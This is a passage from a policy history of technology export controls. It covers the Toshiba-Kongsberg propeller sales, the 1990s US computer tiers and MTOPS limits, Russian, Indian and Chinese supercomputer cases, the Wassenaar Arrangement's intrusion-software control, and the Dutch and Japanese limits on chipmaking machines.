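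Soviet buyers approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba electronics group, in the mid-1970s. The company refused, and a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently took the order, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. The French machines ran on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer. Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, reports that Kongsberg sold 32 computerised controllers in those years, most of them for French machines that cut propellers and turbine blades. The controllers steered five axes at once, and some went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad.

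France never asked CoCom for permission. At a working group in 1976, its delegates disagreed with the American and British view that the embargo covered the whole package. They may have been right, because CoCom's rules at the time probably did not mention computerised controllers. French officials also offered weaker excuses, including that détente had been "in vogue".

The Soviet trade agency Tekmashimport tried again in 1979 through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm. This time Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". In April 1981 the company agreed to sell four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, controlled nine axes at once and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. The Soviets insisted on Kongsberg controllers, and Kongsberg's share came to about $2 million. A second contract in 1983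 covered four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

The companies got their licences by lying about what they were shipping. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was sending a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to an electric utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were a two-axis version it made for Eastern customers. Neither country's customs service could check whether a machine matched its paperwork, so the controls depended on exporters being honest. When Soviet engineers visited the Japanese plant, Toshiba's staff showed them simple operations during the day and the machines' full abilities after everyone else had gone home.

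Hitori Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, exposed the scheme. After the firm dismissed him he reportedly demanded money for his silence, and when nobody paid he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. King's College London also records a rival account in which the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked out what had happened on its own. MITI's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. Japanese police raided the company only in April 1987, after Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, had raised the matter with his Japanese counterpart. Norwegian officials were also slow to act, partly because earlier American accusations had come to nothing.

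The affair reached the press in March 1987. Wicken traces the publicity to the Pentagon's export-control office, which was then fighting moves in Congress to loosen controls and saw the two companies as a perfect example of why the controls mattered. The Norwegian police soon confirmed the accusation, but the office's interest in publicizing it is a reason for caution about its claims of military damage.

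### How much quieter did the machines make Soviet submarines?

Some American politicians claimed that the new propellers had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO could once hear the submarines from 200 miles away but now only from 10. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), one Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would need $25 billion to $30 billion to make up the loss. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests nobody had a reliable way of estimating it.

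The main evidence that Toshiba's machines had a large effect is timing. When Toshiba pointed out that French machines were already in the Soviet Union, an American official replied that the submarines had gone quiet "only after the Toshiba stuff went in", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. But the US Navy said the Soviet improvement began with the Victor III class, which was at sea before Toshiba delivered anything, and it credited new submarine designs more than changes to old boats.

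A submarine's noise also comes from its engines, its reactor pumps and the water flowing past its hull, as well as from its propeller. Wicken infers from Norwegian military statements that machinery was the loudest source, which a better propeller would not quiet. Soviet researchers had published important work on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974. American yards still finished many of their propellers by hand, and experts in the United States and Norway thought that Soviet craftsmen could do the same, though slowly.

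That slowness is probably why the Soviets wanted the machines. The Soviet navy had about 300 submarines, and Norwegian officials and the director of Norway's defence research institute argued that automatic milling let it produce good propellers in much larger numbers. On this view, the sale sped up a change that Soviet designers had already begun. Some of what the United States spent on catching up also had nothing to do with Toshiba, since the US Navy began spending heavily on new ways of detecting submarines in 1983, when Toshiba's first machines were only just arriving.

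American officials first thought the nine-axis machines made submarine propellers, but later decided that the five-axis models did and that the nine-axis ones were used for aircraft carriers. If the later view was right, the Toshiba machines that carried Kongsberg's controllers had little to do with submarines.

### Why allies defect

When a company refuses an order, it loses the money at once, while any gain in security is shared by the whole alliance and depends on everyone else refusing too. After the French sale, Toshiba Machine had lost the business and the Soviet Union had its machines for making propellers anyway. Its managers had little reason to think that a second refusal would achieve more. They then sold the Soviets nine-axis machines, which was a worse leak than the French sale of five-axis machines that had provoked it.

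In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American firm, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because French firms were supplying similar machines, and sent the request to CoCom. The committee turned it down because France had never admitted to its own sales. The company lost its order even though it had followed the procedure, while the French exporters kept their business.

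Suspicion that the rules favored American companies could do nearly as much damage as proof. A Norwegian engineering magazine complained that American products could go to the Soviet Union almost freely, while Norwegian computers had to be slowed down to satisfy CoCom. Wicken reports that many European engineers and businessmen saw the rules as protection for American industry. Whether or not they were right, the burden was uneven. According to figures Wrubel cites, trade with the East made up 1.7 percent of American exports but 2 to 6 percent of the larger European countries' trade.

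Kongsberg felt this pressure more than most. Its computer division had lost money for years and was close to being shut down. It had survived by specialising in controllers for complicated machines, the ones it could not legally sell to its best new market. The Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had broken CoCom's rules in selling 112 of the 141 controllers that went to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Wicken thinks that number makes the case look worse than it was, because many of the 112 were three-axis models that Western governments usually licensed when asked. He counts 17 that gave the Soviets technology CoCom would have refused, ten of them for machines from Forest Line, the successor to Ratier-Forest.

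Governments had reasons not to look closely at exports, because an investigation could reduce exporters' sales and embarrass ministers, while the benefit would go mostly to other countries. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the American licensing office had 488. The Norwegian police found that officials in Norway's trade ministry had destroyed documents about the sales.

European governments openly followed a similar logic in the pipeline dispute, declining to bear costs that Washington was not sharing. The dispute did not cause the Toshiba sale, since the first contract came eight months before martial law in Poland. In both cases, another supplier could fill the order or another ally was still trading. Several countries made propeller machines, so a refusal by Toshiba would have been easy to get around. A refusal by one of the few Dutch and Japanese firms that build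 chipmaking machines today would be much harder to get around.

### Did punishment repair the regime?

The strongest objection to this account is that the violators were caught and the system improved. Several Japanese executives lost their jobs, including Toshiba's chairman and president, although investigators hired by Toshiba found no sign that the parent company had known of the sales. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. Norway closed Kongsberg Trading, the subsidiary involved, and Kongsberg stopped servicing the equipment it had delivered, which may have hurt the Soviet users more than any fine.

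Both countries also changed their rules. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed extending its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. These reforms addressed weaknesses in enforcement, including short time limits. In 1988, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives only over spare parts and software, because the time limit on the machine sales had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

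Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban all Toshiba imports for at least two years. American companies that bought Toshiba parts lobbied against the ban. The Reagan administration also opposed it, and its officials argued in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) that compulsory penalties would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate. The final sanctions, in the National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988), were much weaker than the Senate's proposal. They barred both parent companies from US government contracts for three years, but banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg Trading, which Norway had already closed, so Toshiba's consumer business kept its American customers.

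The reforms also came too late to test properly, because CoCom lasted only until 1994. A system that had missed these sales for years could easily have missed others. In 1988 congressional sources told reporters that Toshiba had sold East Germany a computer-chip assembly line in 1986 and had negotiated to sell it a second in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. If the sources were right, the original investigation overlooked the 1986 sale. But that sale isn't evidence of whether punishment deterred anyone, because it took place before the scandal.

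The punishment was also uneven. The Norwegian police named firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany that they suspected of selling machines with Kongsberg controls. Of the governments involved, only West Germany's cooperated with the inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. French authorities were looking into the Ratier-Forest sale, but the American sanctions named no French company. Norway had investigated itself and published its findings, yet Washington punished a Norwegian company, so other governments had little reason to follow Norway's example.

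## The four computer tiers of the 1990s

After CoCom closed in 1994, the United States began sorting countries on its own. In October 1995 President Clinton announced looser controls on powerful computers, and from January 1996 the Commerce Department placed every country in one of four tiers. These tiers are the closest precedent for the AI chip rule of January 2025, because in both cases officials set a limit on computing speed and varied it with the buyer's country. The computer tiers were still in use in 2006, so there is a decade of evidence about how such limits work over time.

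### Who could buy what

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) created the tiers and set their limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The bureau became BIS in 2002.

Tier 1 covered Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and a few others, which could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2 included South Korea, Poland, South Africa and much of Latin America, where buyers needed a licence only above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 held 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and sales there were practically forbidden.

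In Tier 3, any buyer could get a computer of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a licence. Between 2,000 and 7,000, civilian buyers needed no licence, but armed forces and anyone working on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons did. Above 7,000, every buyer needed a licence. Sellers had to work out which kind of buyer they were dealing with, which was hard in China, where a telephone company or a university might have close ties to the army.

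GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), from the audit agency of Congress, lists six criteria that officials used to place countries in tiers: weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, export controls, relations with the United States, UN sanctions and licensing history. In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) promoted Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to tier 1. The last three had joined NATO that March, so alignment with the United States probably still counted for a good deal.

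The performance limits had a weaker basis than the country lists. A Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no data to support either conclusion. Officials couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level deemed uncontrollable in their own study. No one in the government had assessed what Russian or Chinese weapons designers could do with the computers it was releasing.

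The immediate effect was a lot less licensing. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

### What MTOPS measured and what it missed

MTOPS, like the TPP measure in today's chip rules, is a theoretical peak. It estimates how many operations a computer's processors could carry out each second, and it depends heavily on their clock rate. It leaves out how quickly the processors can fetch data from memory and how well they are connected to each other. Officials, academics and industry representatives who met in December 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS figure by a factor of two.

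Clustering was a bigger problem. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that divides a problem among them. Nobody needed a licence for the individual computers, and the software was available on the internet. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, when the tier 3 limit was 28,000. It includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO called the control system ineffective because the rules applied to each machine separately.

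Experts disagreed about how well a cluster could replace a supercomputer. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but running them was harder than building them. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible.

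In 2000 GAO argued that clusters made the limits useless, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected to a higher limit because it would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build for themselves. The two positions are compatible if the controls hindered those countries, but less than the MTOPS figures implied. The effect also depended on the work, because clusters run problems that divide into nearly independent parts well but are poorly suited to simulations whose parts must constantly exchange data.

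### The limits kept rising

Ordinary chips would have exceeded the limits even without clusters. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers in tier 3. Manufacturers expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn, a four-processor computer of about 24,000 and an eight-processor one of 26,000 by early 2001. The government set the new limit at 28,000, just above what it expected companies to be selling in bulk.

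| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian | Tier 3, military |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | none | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | none | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The February 2000 figures come from *Export Controls*, a GAO official's testimony to the Senate (Johnson, 2000). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) confirms the August figures. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) describes the January 2001 change, which merged tier 2 into tier 1. Until February 1994, American rules treated any machine of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). The 2002 limit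 was almost a thousand times higher.

Most of these increases followed the market, but the one in January 2002 came ahead of it. The computer industry had asked for a higher limit, and the administration told Congress that ten companies would be selling 32-processor servers of nearly 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. When GAO contacted the ten, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to make one, because such machines had little software and few customers. Keeping the old limit would also have lost few sales. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one.

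Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on the market and what they believed they could control. They had not derived it from military uses, and computers at or below that level met 98 percent of the Pentagon's own military computing needs, so the limit no longer kept much of military value from anyone. By December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), computers up to 190,000 MTOPS could be exported without a licence to anywhere except embargoed and sanctioned countries. The government later replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFLOPS, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found the official case for the limit incomplete.

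In 1998 GAO found that tier 3 countries could not easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. American companies dominated the market, Japan had coordinated its supercomputer exports with the United States since 1984, and two of the three Japanese competitors reported no sales to tier 3 countries. Observers estimated that Russia was three to ten years behind the West in computers. The allies were mostly still cooperating, and the United States was raising the limits because its own companies' ordinary products kept exceeding them. The rising limits therefore do not prove that the regime had failed from the start.

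### American computers in Russian nuclear laboratories

The laboratories Arzamas-16, at Sarov, and Chelyabinsk-70, in the Urals, designed most of Russia's nuclear warheads. In 1996 both wanted American computers. IBM and Convex applied for licences to sell to them, and the administration returned the applications without approving or denying them, according to a Federation of American Scientists account of a 1997 congressional hearing.

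Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, didn't apply for an export licence. That autumn it sold four machines to Chelyabinsk-70 for $650,000, according to the Arms Control Association. The company could have recognised the buyer from public information. *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, points out that the Commerce Department's 1995 guide for exporters gave the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons."

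The U.S. government learned of the sales from the buyer, Russia's atomic energy ministry. The minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced in January 1997 that the ministry had American supercomputers, and another official said the next month that it had bought an IBM machine through European middlemen. The sales totaled 16 computers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers*, though GAO counts 17. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid an $8.5 million criminal fine, the legal maximum, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998). Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty later, in 2003, and paid $1 million, plus $182,000 in civil penalties, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced.

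These failures came more from poor screening than from smuggling. Under the rule, salespeople had to judge whether a customer made weapons, and neither company stopped a sale to one of Russia's two best-known weapons laboratories.

Whether the computers made anyone less safe is harder to say. A Department of Energy study that GAO cites concluded that Russia had less to gain from them than China because it already had plenty of data from nuclear tests, though the computers could still add to its confidence in its stockpile. Under the 1996 test ban treaty, American and Russian scientists were discussing how to keep their arsenals reliable without explosions, and simulation is one way to do that. But a 2001 government assessment warned that computers could replace live tests and other weapons work that intelligence agencies watch for. Moving a weapons programme into simulation may therefore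 mean fewer explosions, but it also makes the programme harder to monitor.

### The 1998 law and the checks in China

Congress responded with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the arms control agency had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check every such computer after it arrived.

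The notices helped officials catch some bad sales. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead and required licence applications for 101. Officials approved 16 of those applications, denied six and returned 79 without action, which also blocked the sales. Nine of the 101 applications were for customers who had already received an American computer without a licence. Some exporters got round an objection by shipping a model below 2,000 MTOPS.

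The checks went much worse. In the law's first year American companies exported 390 computers that required a visit, and officials completed 104.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| All other tier 3 countries | 55 | 20 |

China refused all such visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, which accounted for 105 of the missing checks. It conceded little in the agreement it then signed. According to Johnson, China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries carry out any check, let American diplomats attend only by invitation, and ruled out checks more than six months after a computer arrived. Another 82 computers went unchecked because they reached China after the agreement without the Chinese end-user certificate that a check required.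 The US government was partly to blame, because the Commerce Department did not make exporters obtain the certificate until February 1999. By January 2002 the department had more than 700 checks outstanding in China.

Even a completed visit established little more than where the computer was. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing, and the visiting officials had no special training. Examining the computer's records would have shown more, but it would have required experts and a very cooperative host.

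All 104 completed checks were favourable, while one unfinished check suggested that a distributor had passed two computers to a military user. The law also required inspectors to check increasingly ordinary machines. The Commerce Department warned GAO that falling prices would soon make it impossible to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but offered no supporting analysis. Within a year, a single mass-market processor exceeded that threshold.

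### India, the Cray and PARAM

In the mid-1980s, before the tiers existed, India's government wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the weather. The Christian Science Monitor reported in December 1986 that India insisted on the latest models, while some American officials preferred to sell older ones. The head of India's government computing programme compared the older models to goods from a "garbage pit". India also considered a Japanese machine.

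In the official account, given by Kuvelkar (2019) in *Supercomputing in India*, Washington refused the sale, so in 1988 India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own supercomputer. Kuvelkar, a director at C-DAC, leaves out that India did get a Cray for its weather centre, with American staff supervising its use, according to Down To Earth's *Here come the "number-crunchers"*. The magazine dates the decisive refusal to 1989, when the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore wanted a second Cray. C-DAC already existed by then, so that refusal can't explain its founding. Frustration with the terms and slowness of the first purchase is a better explanation.

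The Bangalore sale did not end in a simple refusal either. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) relays a Washington Post account that Cray had built the $10 million machine and Washington proposed stationing company staff at the institute to make sure nobody used it for weapons. India objected, the two sides argued for two years, and India withdrew in December 1992, preferring a machine of its own to a monitored one.

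C-DAC had three years and 300 million rupees to build a computer that could do a billion calculations a second. It delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, using imported processors called transputers. By early 1993 it had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. A PARAM cost about $350,000, while most Crays cost millions. A Cray executive complained that the American government had created a competitor.

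The refusal explains why India started when it did, and probably why the government kept funding the work, but it did not make India independent of American technology. Later PARAMs ran on American processors, and by 2019 four of the five fastest computers in India were Crays, including one at the Bangalore institute that had failed to get one in 1992. C-DAC's fastest machine ranked seventh. The denial had ended long before 2019. *Made in America?* (The Washington Post, 1998) reports that, according to American officials, Digital Equipment shipped the same institute a supercomputer in 1996, the year the tiers took effect.

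Outside scrutiny clearly fell. When Indian engineers tried to use the weather centre's Cray supercomputer for urgent work on a fighter aircraft and missiles, the Cray's supervisors turned them away. Nobody outside India had that power over a PARAM, and India even refused to let American energy officials test the machine's speed. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which is central to India's nuclear programme, and a defence research body built their own supercomputers because Washington had barred the use of the Cray for nuclear and space work.

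None of this shows that PARAM contributed to the nuclear tests of May 1998. The Energy Department's study found that test data mattered more than computers, and that personal computers were good enough for designing simple weapons. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project thought that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the refusal to sell it one, since being able to make a weak weapon does not entitle a country to buy a strong one. That is a fair reply if the homemade machine is much weaker. Cray's representative said it was weaker, but not by enough to win customers back.

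### Sunway TaihuLight and the blocked Intel chips

In February 2015 the Commerce Department blacklisted four Chinese supercomputing institutions, saying it believed they had used their Tianhe computers for work on nuclear explosives. This stopped Intel from supplying the chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, another Chinese machine, built with Chinese-designed processors, took first place in the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, and held it for two years. It ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second.

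Despite the timing, the ban did not produce the machine, because 16 months is too short to design a processor and build a computer around it. The Sunway line already had a supercomputer with Chinese processors in 2011. At most, the ban gave the Chinese government another reason to keep funding a programme it already wanted.

Tianhe-2 is the better example of substitution. Its builders had planned to use Intel's accelerator chips, and after the ban they designed replacements. The upgraded machine entered the ranking in 2018 and was fourth, at 61.4 petaflops, on the November 2019 list that Kuvelkar summarises. So the ban probably delayed that project by two or three years. It had much less effect elsewhere. China had 227 of the 500 computers on the 2019 list, and only 30 of the 500 lacked Intel processors, so at least 197 of the Chinese ones still used Intel.

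TaihuLight was also fairly open at first. Its builders gave technical details to Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the ranking, and he published them. Chinese teams won an international prize in 2016 and 2017 for atmospheric and earthquake simulations they ran on it. Published work doesn't rule out secret work on the same machine, and in April 2021 the Commerce Department blacklisted the centre that runs it, citing military uses. Around the same time, Chinese centres stopped entering their newest machines in the ranking. Fear of further sanctions is a common and plausible explanation, though the Chinese government has never confirmed it.

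The United States gave up more scrutiny in India than in China because it had more there to begin with. American supervisors had controlled who used the Cray at India's weather centre, and a computer built in India ended that kind of control. In China, American officials had managed to visit only one computer in 191, so they had never learned much from computer sales about what Chinese scientists were doing.

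## The Wassenaar Arrangement: a common list without a common policy

While American officials were sorting countries into computer tiers, they were also negotiating a replacement for the embargo with their old CoCom partners. The 17 members opened talks in November 1993 and agreed on a successor in December 1995, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The new arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they met, began work in 1996. It now has 42 members, including Russia, the successor to the Soviet Union, which CoCom had targeted.

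### One list and 42 licensing offices

Unlike CoCom, Wassenaar was designed without a target. Its founding document states that it will "not be directed against any state or group of states", a clause quoted in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The official aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and dual-use technology, but Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that most members had countries such as Iran and North Korea in mind.

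Members keep two common lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods, and amend them once a year at a meeting in Vienna. Every member has to agree to a change, so one government can block an addition. Each member requires licences for listed goods under its own law and decides for itself who gets them. Unlike in CoCom, one member cannot veto another's sale.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that one member may approve a sale that another has refused. If the refusal came within the previous three years, the approving government should tell the other members within 60 days, but the goods may have shipped by then. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had to lie to get their machines to Leningrad, whereas a Wassenaar member can license such a sale openly.

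The list still matters outside the arrangement. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but have adopted similar controls, and the European Union turns the list into law for all its member states. China applied to join in the 2000s. According to a June 2026 account by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the application stalled because members worried about China's record on weapons proliferation, and China then lost interest. China, now the target of most American controls, is therefore not bound by the list and cannot vote on it.

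### The 2013 control on "intrusion software"

In December 2013 the members added controls aimed at the software that governments were buying to break into people's phones and computers. Researchers had recently found that governments were using FinFisher, made by the Gamma group, and products of the Italian firm Hacking Team against dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that either takes or changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside.

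The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software covered the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and the technology for developing it. In export law, technology includes know-how such as documents and technical advice. The controls did not cover intrusion software itself, because that would have made an exporter of anyone who carried an infected phone across a border.

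Security researchers need the same know-how. Someone who finds a flaw often writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, to prove the flaw is real and help the manufacturer fix it. Companies also hire testers to attack their own networks with tools that generate and deliver exploits. Wassenaar exempts information in the public domain, so a researcher could publish a dangerous exploit where criminals could read it without needing a licence, but might need a licence to send it privately to a manufacturer abroad.

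The Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft of the American rule in May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would by default have denied licences for tools that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that colleague's country, even if both people work in the same American office, so security teams at multinational companies might have needed licences to talk to each other.

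The draft drew more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it would have to request thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. BIS answered that the draft covered only information about how to build something that exploits a flaw, not information about the flaw itself. This did little to reassure researchers, because a good bug report often contains both.

Defenders of the control could point out that the EU had applied the same text since the end of 2014 without shutting down security research. But in 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as a sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it found the licensing rules too complicated to deal with in time. It would have paid contestants for the flaws they found and passed them to the manufacturers.

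The United States never adopted the draft. In 2016 it asked the other members to renegotiate, but they agreed to almost no changes that December. A year later, with security researchers advising the American delegation, the members agreed to narrow the text. They replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which fits the systems spyware companies sell better than ordinary testing tools. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", meaning reports to the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The American version took effect in 2022, with a further exception for most security work.

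A control on software can hinder the people who make systems safer, although most of the harm in the American case was only predicted, because the draft rule never took effect. The benefit was also doubtful at first. Italy had given Hacking Team a licence covering much of the world and revoked it only in April 2016, after leaked emails exposed the company's customers. The 2017 exemption for bug reports worked because they have an obvious legitimate recipient, the person who can fix the bug. A similar exemption for AI model weights would be harder to write, because an outside safety tester may need the whole model rather than a description of one flaw.

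### Russia and the list after 2022

Russia, a member, blocked neither the intrusion-software control nor its later correction. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made agreement much harder.

At the plenary that December, members still added entries for submarine motors and supersonic flight technology after reviewing 105 national proposals. They left quantum technology undecided, though Brockmann, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, thought it would probably have needed more time regardless of the politics. In 2023 Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology, according to Brockmann and Héau in the next year's edition. The Netherlands planned to propose controls on chipmaking machines, but its trade minister said Russia might block those too.

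Members agreed on few changes in 2024, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) attributes to Russia's behaviour. They updated the intrusion-software entries that year but could not agree on quantum computers, according to a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes covering lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. As members prepared to meet in Vienna in December 2026, the list still lacked the controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking that many of them had already adopted at home.

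The other members cannot remove Russia. The arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that expelling Russia would need Russia's own vote. Lind and Mastanduno add that Russia has used the arrangement's information exchange to gather intelligence.

Russia does not explain all of the delay, since adding an item can take up to three years even when relations are good. Brockmann and Héau also observe that critics tend to judge the arrangement by how well it serves competition with China, although its founders meant it to protect international stability. It still has some use in that competition. SIPRI points out that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing in Vienna before adopting them as national and EU controls.

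### Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines

The United States restricted sales of its own advanced chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. An American official told Reuters at the time that the controls would lose their effect if other countries did not join. The two most important were the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron and several other equipment makers. The three governments reportedly reached a deal in January 2023, but never published its terms.

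Japan's rule took effect in July 2023. It covers 23 types of equipment for cleaning silicon wafers, depositing and etching thin layers, heat treatment, printing circuits and testing. The rule sorts countries into two tiers without naming China. Exporters need a separate licence for each sale unless they are selling to one of 42 friendly countries and regions.

The Dutch government announced its controls in March 2023, issued the regulation in June and applied it from September. It had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines from China since 2019. The new rule added some equipment for depositing layers and the more advanced of ASML's immersion machines, which print with deep-ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. A chipmaker can use immersion machines to make fairly advanced chips without extreme-ultraviolet ones by exposing each layer several times.

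The Dutch and Japanese controls left several gaps. They came 9 to 11 months after the American ones, and Chinese buyers stocked up in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in early 2023 to 46 percent in the third quarter, according to the company's quarterly results, although some of those sales were older orders that ASML was only then filling. The Dutch and Japanese rules also covered listed machines, while the American ones restricted help from American engineers and anything destined for an advanced Chinese chip plant. In 2025 the Trump administration was still negotiating with both countries to stop their engineers from maintaining machines already in China.

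Another gap concerned older machines. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two older generations that only ASML makes, a step described in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The Dutch government began requiring its own licences for them in September 2024. This closed the gap, but it also showed European governments that Washington might widen the terms of a deal after they had accepted it.

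### Matching controls from 2024

Other members then began to adopt the controls that Russia was blocking, an approach that officials call "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS lists a dozen steps in 2024, including these:

| Date in 2024 | Country | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
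| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Semiconductors, quantum technology |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, newest transistor designs, 3D printing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, electron microscopes |

The American rule of September 2024 also let exporters send 24 controlled technologies without a licence to countries that had equivalent controls. Eleven countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, qualified for at least some of them. Like the offer Congress made to neutral countries in 1985, the rule rewarded export enforcement and set no conditions on safe use.

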